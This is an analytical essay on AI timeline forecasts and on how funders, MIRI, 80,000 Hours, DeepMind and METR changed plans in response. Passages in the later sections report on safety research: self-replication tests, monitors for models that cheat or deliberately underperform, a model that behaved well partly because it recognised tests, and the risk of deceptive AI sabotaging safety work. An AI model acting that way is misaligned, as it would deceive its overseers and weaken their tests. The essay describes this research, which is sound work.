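If most forecasters overreacted, those who resisted short timelines should have had better arguments. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives one of the most detailed arguments against short timelines. Erdil's median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, with a 30% chance of this happening within ten.

Erdil argued that people who extrapolate "AI progress" rarely say which trend they mean. He preferred to extrapolate revenue, and estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for work that people could do remotely. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But industries that grow this fast usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year during the 1990s, and then its growth slowed about tenfold.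 Erdil thought the growth rate of AI revenue would most plausibly fall by around 30% with each doubling.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has since passed $100 billion a year, in July 2026. It would have to grow another 200-fold, or double 7.6 times, to reach $20 trillion. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025, and at that pace the remaining doublings would take about three and a half years. If growth instead slows by 30% with each doubling, they would take about 15 years, ending around 2041. Erdil's date therefore still holds up fairly well if he is right about the slowdown. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but one quarter is weak evidence about the next decade.

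Erdil's second argument is that AI can't speed up its own development very much without more computing power and real-world data. He gave a 10% chance that within a decade AI algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as before is far below a tenfold speedup, and doesn't settle whether his argument is right. Erdil also expected automating AI research to be about as hard as automating remote work in general. The evidence from 2026 counts against this, because AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research while it still failed at nearly all month-long office projects.

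Erdil also expects AI workers to be expensive. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching and writing a report. This pattern fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things evolution has made easy for people are hard for computers. Erdil concludes that automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computation as the brains of the people now doing it. In early 2025 the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per Nvidia H100 chip or equivalent, about the same as when ChatGPT launched.

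One reply is that AI workers could think faster than people and share whatever they learn, so a unit of computation might be worth more in an AI than in a brain. Erdil accepts this for the long run, but points out that AI already had some of these advantages and revenue per chip did not yet reflect them. That may be changing, since the price of renting an H100 rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, which suggests that customers were getting more value from each chip.

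In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because people and institutions change slowly and safety rules limit what companies can automate. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. This is an objection to early dates for transformative AI, but it has little bearing on HLMI, which requires only that machines could do the work.

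The evidence from 2026 on their argument is mixed. Companies and programmers adopted coding agents within months, and people used AI for more of their work than most LEAP forecasters had expected. But software is unusually easy to change, and AI still hasn't had a large effect on GDP.

A 2025 panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a survey of 475 people, mostly researchers. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result isn't a timeline, because the question gave no date and someone who expected a new method within a year could have given the same answer. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. In 2026 an ordinary language model disproved a famous conjecture, and coding agents became much more useful without any visible progress on learning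 from experience. Both developments suggest that existing methods had further to go than many people supposed, but neither shows that those methods will lead to AGI.

Erdil, the best-known sceptic, has also shortened his timeline. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate with Cotra and Kokotajlo, his median estimate was that AI could do 99% of remote jobs in 40 years. By April 2025, his median for a similar milestone was 20 years. He still expected wider economic effects to take longer, and *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports a median of 30 to 35 years or more for US economic growth above 5%.

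### Noise or responsiveness?

The 2025 post argues that forecasters keep postponing a failed prediction, citing Metaculus's move from 2030 to 2033 during the year. That criticism would be strong if the dates had only moved later, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues announced earlier dates, writing "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Some reversals are a good sign, because a forecaster whose probabilities keep moving in the same direction should eventually expect the next change and make it immediately.

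Reversals can also come from noise in a forecaster's judgement. Greenblatt calls his guesses unstable and says he moderately lengthened his timeline in a single week just by thinking about it more. Carlsmith reports similar swings in how worried he is about AI. He passes on Katja Grace's suggestion that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking about.

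The forecasters' stated reasons help separate the two. Lifland gave specific reasons for lengthening his timeline in July 2025, including METR's trial and the errors that titotal and others had found in his model. But he writes that he forgets exactly why he earlier moved his median to 2038 and then to 2035. When Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he credited an argument by Lifland and a colleague, but added that he probably found it convincing because events such as a slowdown in gains from larger training runs had already shaped his intuitions. In April 2026, he and Lifland could point to new measurements.

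Forecasters may have reacted too little to some evidence and too much to other evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. The AI record roughly fits this pattern. The scaling results of 2020 were strong evidence, but most researchers barely changed their forecasts. GPT-5 was close to the existing trend, yet many people treated it as a sign that progress had stalled.

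The revision of November 2026 is harder to classify. Kokotajlo again treated 2027 as the likely year for a decisive milestone, as he had in January 2025. If METR's report on Anthropic is right, it was strong evidence that justified a large revision. If the true speed-up was closer to METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the forecasters gave a noisy measurement too much weight, and their dates should move later again as better data arrive.

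## How did funders change what they paid for?

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, more than doubled its spending on that work in 2025, even though most published timelines lengthened that year. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November. The organization gives away money mainly on behalf of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and began funding work on AI risk in 2015. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assumed that it had supplied about two thirds of all spending in the field by 2022.

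The table combines their figure for 2021 with later totals from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (about September 2026). Only rows that cover the same work are comparable. "Fieldbuilding" means training people for AI safety work and helping them find it.

| Year | Work covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | all AI risk | $80 million |
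| 2024 | technical safety research | $46 million |
| 2025 | technical safety research | $157 million |
| 2024 | technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million |
| 2025 | technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million |
| 2026 | technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | over $1 billion expected |

Some other funders make much smaller grants. One fund listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for applicants, gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million, 800 times the top of that range.

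### Planning for a 10% chance

Open Philanthropy made AI a priority because of a small chance that transformative AI would arrive early. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of it arriving within 20 years, a passage that Berger (2025) calls prescient in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. The funder also looks for causes that other philanthropists neglect, and few philanthropists were interested in AI risk in 2015.

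An estimated 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 gave little guidance on what to fund. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quote a colleague who in 2020 could not tell whether tighter regulation would reduce the risk or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. The funder therefore paid for academic research, new institutions and training. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project whose first cohort had five fellows. That project became MATS, which by 2026 was training about 100 people at a time.

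In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra for a report on biological anchors, which put the median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI at about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* predicted that the report would affect millions of dollars in funding. In *AMA*, Cotra (2021) told a reader that the difference between 2050 and 2032 was "a big deal" and would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. She said her colleagues were working on projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines.

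### The FTX Future Fund

A second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, appeared in 2022. It gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and by October it had granted about $31 million for work on AI risk. It also offered large prizes for arguments that would change its forecasts about AI, presumably because it expected better forecasts to lead to better grants.

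FTX and its Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched. Funding fell just as timelines were about to shorten, for a reason unrelated to AI. The loss of expected money was much greater than the loss of actual grants. In early October, Cook and Corlouer had counted $32.3 billion available to the effective altruism movement, including $17 billion from Bankman-Fried. They guessed that about 15% of the total would go to AI risk, which makes his share of the AI risk money roughly $2.5 billion. Organisations that had planned to grow using his money had to reconsider, whatever they believed about AGI.

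### How fast should a funder spend?

A few weeks before the collapse, Cook and Corlouer published a model of how quickly funders should spend as AGI approaches. It treats all the money for AI risk as belonging to one funder, who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder buys research into making AGI safe and influence over the people developing it, then invests the rest:

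change in money = r × money − spending on research − spending on influence

Here r, the rate at which the funder's capital grows, is set at 20% a year, falling to 8.5% over the next decade.

Spending has steeply diminishing returns in the model. The research gained in a year is proportional to that year's spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the budget buys only 23% more. Spending $50 million in each of two years buys 62% more research than spending $100 million in one. Diminishing returns are a reason to spread the money out and growing capital is a reason to wait, but the chance that AGI will arrive before the funder has spent its money is a reason to spend sooner.

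Research and influence combine into a quantity called preparedness, S. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives even odds of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. The model looks for the spending schedule that maximises

∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the funder's timeline, the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The integral averages the chance of success over every date on which AGI might arrive. A shorter timeline gives more weight to the early years, when only money already spent can help.

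The table shows roughly what share of its capital the model tells the funder to spend each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The highest and lowest rates are both for the hard case, probably because of the S-shaped curve. When the problem is hard, the funder starts on the flat lower part of the curve, where a little more work barely improves the odds. If the funder has decades, it can let its capital grow until it can afford to reach the steep part, but if AGI is likely by 2030, the funder has to try at once.

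Actual spending was below every figure in the table. Cook and Corlouer estimated that Open Philanthropy spent less than 3% of its AI money in 2021, and the Future Fund less than 2%. These rates depend on guesses about how much of each fortune was meant for AI, such as a sixth of Open Philanthropy's $17.8 billion. Under that guess, the 12% advised for a 2040 median and medium difficulty is about $360 million a year. Open Philanthropy spent $80 million in 2021, and its main AI safety total was close to the advised amount only in 2025.

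The $1 billion expected for 2026 is about a third of the original one-sixth share for AI, which matches the model's recommended spending rate for a 2030 median. But that share has probably grown. If half of the $17.8 billion were now available for AI, $1 billion would be only 11% of that half.

The model gives only rough percentages. It has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". When he drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, which is still more than funders were spending, but by a much smaller margin. The model also assumes that the returns to spending stay constant, although its creators thought funders were short of large, promising projects and of people to assess them. A funder short of both has to hire staff and help start organisations before it can spend 12% of its capital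 well.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to estimate how much a better forecast would improve a funder's chance of success. A funder that moved from near certainty in a 2039 median to near certainty in a 2027 median, and changed its spending to match, would raise its chance of success by 35% to 40% in relative terms. Shifting less than ten percentage points of belief from one timeline to the other made almost no difference. For a funder undecided between the two, a shift of that size moves the median by about a year, so most of forecasters' quarter-to-quarter revisions would not justify a new budget.

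### Why spending rose after 2024

In March 2025 Berger, the funder's chief executive, wrote that it had committed only about $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 and that this was "too slow". He attributed the pace to difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointing results from earlier technical grants, not to long timelines. He also conceded that the funder had been slow to see how AI progress was making such research more valuable. More capable models let researchers observe and test dangers that had previously been theoretical.

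Concern about short timelines may have slowed the technical grants for a while. Cotra had led them, but in 2024 she decided to focus on tracking AI's abilities and planning for transformative AI arriving within a few years. The search for an experienced outsider to replace her failed, and a colleague took over late that year.

Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research, with at least $40 million to give. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* cited as a reason that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. In a March 2026 letter, the funder's chief executive put more emphasis on tractability, writing that better models had made experiments more useful, so the main obstacles were now money and talent rather than a lack of productive lines of work. The funder's technical grants more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million.

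Coefficient Giving also increased its total giving by over 50% in 2025. At that rate, its main AI safety total would have grown from $168 million to about $250 million, but it reached $351 million. The larger overall budget could therefore account for a little under half of the increase, and the rest reflects a greater share for AI.

In the same letter, Berger wrote that people with short timelines had predicted AI progress much more accurately than he had. Each year he had half expected it to slow down. Even so, he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because his staff might do more good by helping new organisations start, which takes more work per dollar. Six months later the funder was on track to almost triple the 2025 total, and it had committed $352 million in August alone.

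Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for the 2026 increase. First, many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The head of its AI grantmaking had also moved to a shorter timeline, citing coding agents, AI companies' revenue and personal experience using AI. Second, it expects a wave of new donors, and organisations need time to grow before they can use much more money well. Good Ventures was also eager to give faster, according to the March letter.

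These reasons are hard to separate, because the AI boom that shortens timelines also makes potential donors richer. Spending on biosecurity provides a partial comparison. It grew about as fast as AI safety spending, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. This similarity is only limited evidence that money was the main cause of both increases, because the funder worries that AI will help people design dangerous pathogens, which makes a shorter AI timeline a reason to spend more on biosecurity too.

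Timelines had a clearer effect on how Coefficient Giving works. In 2025 it set up a team to decide what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, and in spring 2026 it was recruiting for "Short Timelines Special Projects". A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved $10 million for him to set up an AI safety institute. Faster approval also saves staff time, and Coefficient Giving described people as a bigger bottleneck than funding in its recruitment notice. It says each grantmaker handles an average of at least $10 million a year, so granting $1 billion in a year would take up to 100 grantmakers.

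The funder's other AI teams plan for a range of timelines, and it thinks most of its grants would be worth making even if AGI were far off. It gave Epoch AI $68 million over three years, which would be odd if it were sure that the crucial events will happen in 2027. It has also begun to consider AI in its global health work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million programme to help advances in AI benefit people's health, particularly in poorer countries.

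### Did long timelines misdirect the money?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad forecasts control its grants and of promoting those forecasts over better ones. By bad forecasts he meant a median AGI date more than 30 years away and a chance of catastrophe below 10%. He asked for contrary evidence from before ChatGPT, because he thought people had been penalised socially for short timelines until then. He is not a neutral observer, since his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had sought funding from Open Philanthropy and had been told to expect decisions based on such views.

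Documents from the time largely support him about the dates. In November 2021 Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI grants, estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100. A month later, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he called Cotra's method the biggest influence on his timeline apart from his trust in other people's views. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031. He told Yudkowsky that his own earlier dates might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

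The accusation also covered effective altruists in Oxford, but it is weaker there. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* described a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight staff members drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034.

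Open Philanthropy's staff were also working on shorter forecasts before ChatGPT. Cotra revised her forecast to 2040 in August 2022. Davidson's extension of her model appeared two months after ChatGPT, but an engineer who worked on it says the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Neither example provides what Yudkowsky wanted, which was proof that such views had determined how substantial amounts of money were spent.

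Buck Shlegeris replied that he thinks most of the funder's AI safety money was aimed at worlds with shorter timelines and higher risk, because staff believed they could make more difference there. Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, a major recipient of the funder's grants. His best evidence is a 2016 post where Karnofsky wrote that the 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was important to giving AI such a high priority, which shows that an unlikely early date influenced the budget. Karnofsky adds that between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time on what the funder should do if it had only ten, five or three years. Shlegeris gives no breakdown of grants to support his claim about most of the money.

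Cotra's 2021 answer is the best dated evidence for the opposing view, that the funder's timeline affected its grants. If a median of 2032 would have changed the funder's priorities, then a median that was too late probably did some harm. Her answer also shows that the funder was actively looking for reasons to shorten its timeline, which doesn't fit the idea that it was protecting a comfortable belief.

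Karnofsky argues that a better forecast might still have led to worse grants. As he remembers it, many people with the shortest timelines wanted more alignment research and less policy work, and some treated spending itself as a measure of success. He is glad the funder didn't follow them on either point. Berger's admission about 2024 suggests that those people were partly right about technical research, although by then Karnofsky was no longer in charge and the models had become much more useful for experiments.

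Long timelines probably weren't the main reason that total spending was so low. Cook and Corlouer advised spending at least 5% a year even with a median forecast of 2050, but the funder spent less than 3%. By 2024 many forecasters had shortened their timelines a great deal, yet technical research still received only about $50 million. Reputation affected some decisions too. One commenter recalled a grant report on MIRI in which the funder considered giving between $0.5 million and $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send.

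The claim about promotion partly concerns Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI essay contest. Yudkowsky complains that all the prize money went to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. A commenter replied that the funder held the contest only because the Future Fund had started one and then collapsed, and that the funder didn't seem excited about the entries. Berger and Oehlsen cite the contest as a sign of openness, saying the top prize went to a Forecasting Research Institute paper that strongly challenged the funder's views. If Yudkowsky is right about the winners, the funder was open mainly to criticism that would have made its timelines, which were already too long, even longer.

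Yudkowsky also suspected that grantees and hired forecasters told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. But a researcher who had worked at a centre it funded remembered a staff member who refused to reveal an opinion in case grantees adapted to it. The forecasts don't support his suspicion either. Cotra's report expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, while the superforecasters of 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. People trying to please Open Philanthropy would have given a much higher figure. Yudkowsky partly conceded this, accepting that the superforecasters may just have been worse at predicting AI than Open Philanthropy.

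Yudkowsky did not concede that Cotra's report had been useful. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had changed each input in her spreadsheet to one he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if a method can produce either 2030 or 2050, people start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions. According to Cotra, a funder that had adopted inputs like his would have set different priorities.

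## How did research groups and career advisers change their plans?

Research groups that changed course after 2020 usually gave short timelines as one of several reasons. Most had also lost confidence in their earlier work or seen a new opportunity. The table lists four cases in which an organisation cut back existing work.

| Group | Announced | Earlier plan | What it cut back | What it put first |
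|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | December 2020 | new theoretical foundations for AI | the research push it began in 2017 | a search for a better plan |
| MIRI | January 2024 | technical research on making AI safe | much of that research | policy and public communication |
| 80,000 Hours | March 2025 | advice on careers in many causes | new material unrelated to AI | careers that help AGI go well |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team | December 2025 | complete explanations of how models work | its main tool for that purpose | nearer-term safety problems |

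### MIRI turns to politics

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent AI would be more moral. He came to think this was completely wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want. From 2013 it concentrated on the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and decide. In 2017 it began a mostly secret project to find a new way to build AI that people could align, without the training methods behind today's models.

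MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that this project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the institute's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly for when he thought AGI might arrive. He argued that alignment research has a deadline, so a group that is too far behind should switch to something that could still be ready for the first AGI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others looked for new ideas.

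Soares gave no date for AGI, so it is unclear whether his timeline had shortened. A group whose research falls far enough behind faces the same choice even if its timeline hasn't shortened.

MIRI took three more years to settle on a new plan. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its main goal was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

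GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and made it seem more likely that AGI needed few new ideas. But MIRI already had short timelines, and the political response surprised it more. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in Time, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum that year by asking the guests for their probability that AI would lead to doomsday.

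In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI, or about 2032. That was no earlier than the Metaculus forecast of January 2025, so it wasn't an unusually short timeline. The new strategy depended more on the belief that alignment would take far longer than nine years. Anyone who believed this would have had little reason to return to research if the forecast had moved a few years later.

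One staff member published a dissent within the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. The dissenter wanted more technical work on safety standards, aimed at regulators and decision-makers in AI companies, and expected regulation to achieve little in the next one to three years. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

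In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it hoped governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for "a very long time", until someone found a realistic way forward, so that slow research would have the time it needed. In December MIRI (2024) was still supporting some alignment research, but thought an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. That month a member of its communications team wrote that MIRI had set up teams for communications and technical governance and was doing "much less" alignment research.

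### Plans that don't need a date

Google DeepMind's safety researchers were uncertain when powerful AI would arrive, so they favoured safety measures that the company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) called this an "anytime" approach, and thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. They therefore concentrated on measures that fit the way companies already train models. Some other methods might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but it was unclear whether those would be ready in time.

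Shah and colleagues' approach covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence for later. They can postpone those risks only if AI's abilities grow without large jumps as computing power and research effort increase, because they plan to test each safety method on one generation of models before the next arrives. They accept that computing power and research effort might both grow very fast once AI automates research. People would then have little time to notice problems, so AI might have to do more of the safety work itself.

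Yoshua Bengio and others used a similar phrase, "anytime preparedness", for a plan that keeps more of the slow work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes running short and long projects side by side, so that the best available result is ready whenever it is needed. The short project is a guardrail that estimates how much harm carrying out a user's request could cause. The long one is a different kind of AI with much stronger safety guarantees. This plan fits Bengio's own forecast of 5 to 20 years, because no single project would suit that whole range.

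Testing models for dangerous abilities is also useful whenever AGI arrives, and the group now called METR formed around this work. It began as ARC Evals, a project led by Beth Barnes inside the Alignment Research Center. In an early statement, ARC Evals described itself as a small team doing "early-stage and experimental" work and took no position on whether AI should progress faster or slower. It argued that nobody could predict when AI would become dangerous, and that events might then move too fast for people to wait and see.

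The team tested whether a model could keep running on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and make copies of itself. Researchers gave the model a task, such as installing another language model on a server, and repeatedly asked it for its next action. They carried out the safe actions and simulated the others. For example, if the model sent an email, a researcher replied as the recipient. Even the best public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps.

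ARC Evals then became an independent non-profit, METR, which counts 2023 as its first full year. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes agreed that its work included deciding which threats matter, building tests for them, and advising on how companies and governments should respond to the results. By late 2025, METR was extending its time-horizon measurements and helping companies with their safety policies, according to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). Its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes better automated monitors for catching models that cheat on a test or deliberately do badly.

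Testing can show when a company needs protection from a model, but someone else has to provide that protection. If a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, the result is reassuring only until a more capable model passes. ARC Evals had said from the start that once a model could copy itself, its developer would need another argument for safety, such as strong security or evidence that the model was aligned.

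### Interpretability without full understanding

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, once hoped to understand completely how a model works. In September 2025 he told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of this goal was probably dead. That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved to problems that matter more directly for making AGI safe.

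The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate concepts that people can try to name. Researchers judged the tools by how accurately they could reconstruct the original activity. They improved that accuracy, but couldn't say how much would be enough or what it would allow them to do. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built from these concepts to handle unfamiliar data better, but this proved mostly false. The tools were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

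Nanda's team now begins most projects with a "proxy task", a test on today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task to test whether they have learned anything.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They only partly understood the model, and the best method simply compared two prompts. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used this result to argue that researchers can do useful safety work without a complete explanation.

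Short timelines were a secondary reason for the change. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five, because it thinks early AGI is the most important case to influence. But it would still want quick feedback if AGI were 20 years away, and its disappointment with the old approach might have been enough by itself to prompt the change.

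One commenter objected that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only ideas likely to work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the related criticism that interpretability takes substantial resources, but reviewers compare its results with those of simpler methods that don't look inside the model. Researchers therefore keep methods that improve their scores, even if those methods explain nothing.

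The team concedes that basic science may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they argue that researchers already prefer such work, so the next person to join the field will probably do more good on other work. This reasoning is sound for one person choosing a project, but less helpful for deciding how many people should continue with basic science if most of the field follows the advice.

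### Hobbhahn's question

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, asked what an AI company should do if it believed it would build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), he gave 2027 as his median date for AI that could replace a top researcher at an AI company. He thought even people who disagreed should give such timelines more than a 10% chance, and that this was enough to require a plan, but he had found only partial plans.

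Hobbhahn's own sketch had two minimum goals, to keep the company's model from being stolen and to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research could not deceive its developers. His first priorities were therefore security, tests, research on deception, and ways to monitor and restrain a model that might be untrustworthy. He wanted companies to keep models reasoning in words that people can read, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary uses. Better alignment training and fundamental research came second. With two or three years left, he considered it too risky to rely on working out the fundamentals first.

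His forecast for 2025 was a little early. He expected AI to handle machine learning tasks of two to four hours reliably by the end of that year. The best 80% time horizon METR measured reached about three hours in May 2026, though on a different mix of tasks.

A commenter named Akash pointed out that the sketch assumed governments would do nothing. He suggested a second plan: show officials what dangerous models can do, decide in advance what the trailing companies should do if one pulled far ahead, and draft proposals for when governments became alarmed. Another commenter thought Hobbhahn had said too little about alignment itself, because detecting a deceptive model helps only if the company then stops using it. A third objected to Hobbhahn's claim that leaving out any of the first priorities would very likely lead to catastrophe. Hobbhahn agreed that this was too strong and said he meant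 that the risk would be unacceptably high.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a "wish list" rather than a prediction. The plan sets out the best course the group could devise, starting from a world much like that of *AI 2027*, and is partly a policy proposal for the United States.

### Should slow research continue?

Hobbhahn still wanted some people to work on fundamentals. To make that work useful sooner, he suggested that researchers could write 100 detailed project proposals now and have AI carry them out once it can. He imagined AI doing 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than one year.

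This hope is also an argument for waiting. Suppose a project needs 20 years of human work, and in five years AI starts doing such work ten times faster. If people start now, AI will finish the remaining 15 years of work in 18 months, compared with two years if it does the whole project. Five years of human effort would bring the result forward by only six months, or by less than three weeks if AI were a hundred times faster.

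The case for starting now is stronger if AI speeds up some parts of the work much less than others. In the same example, if AI only doubled the speed, five years of human effort would be worth two and a half years at the end. AI seems to speed up choosing which questions matter and judging unclear results less than other work, since Greenblatt found that its judgement was improving more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. People also need to understand the research well enough to check what the AI produces, because a deceptive AI could sabotage the work. The slow projects will also have the time they need if AGI arrives later than expected or governments agree to a long pause.

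The main argument against slow, fundamental research is that it takes skilled people away from work that would certainly be useful if AGI came soon. Early results also may not transfer to later kinds of AI, and Nanda's team thinks much of the existing work in its field won't. Fundamental research therefore looks most worthwhile where it has stayed relevant through several generations of models, or where it produces questions and standards that people could give to an AI.

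### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also researched and promoted careers in other fields. On 20 March 2025, the charity announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). Bowerman wrote that AGI by 2030 was plausible, which most staff would not have predicted five years earlier. The charity also wanted to influence AGI before governments settled the laws on it, and it didn't have enough staff to cover AI properly alongside other fields.

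The shift to AI affected some of 80,000 Hours' services more than others. Its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, while its podcast had covered many subjects. It kept its old articles and continued to list jobs in other fields, though it applied a stricter standard to them, because listing them took little effort away from AI. But each new article on another subject meant one fewer on AGI. According to *80000 Hours Pivots to AI and How EA Should Handle Community*, about 80% of new material would be about AGI. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons could still qualify if it helped the world cope with advanced AI.

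The 80,000 Hours announcement advised both students and mid-career people to check whether their plans matched their own timelines, and to consider work that would produce results sooner. For students, this counts against long training that leads to a first job only in the 2030s. Mid-career people could often change jobs within a year, and the charity planned more headhunting, which probably favours people who are ready for a role. Staff also suggested that specialists in nuclear safety and biosecurity consider how short AI timelines could affect their work. 80,000 Hours did not think everyone who wanted to do good should move into AI.

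The longest objection came from a reader in effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to. She argued that no new project could quickly replace a trusted site built over 13 years, and that people who weren't ready to accept one view of the future would lose a route into other important fields. She added that if AGI was five years away, the world immediately needed nuclear and biosecurity experts at their best, whether or not they believed the forecast. She wanted the charity to launch its AI work under another name.

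A staff member replied that a separate site was still possible, but that the existing one didn't reflect how urgent the charity believed the problem was. This explains why the site had to change, but it doesn't replace what other fields would lose. Another critic accused the charity of declaring the comparison between causes finished. Koehler, who works at the charity, answered that every organisation has to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

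### Did the work change, and did anyone turn back?

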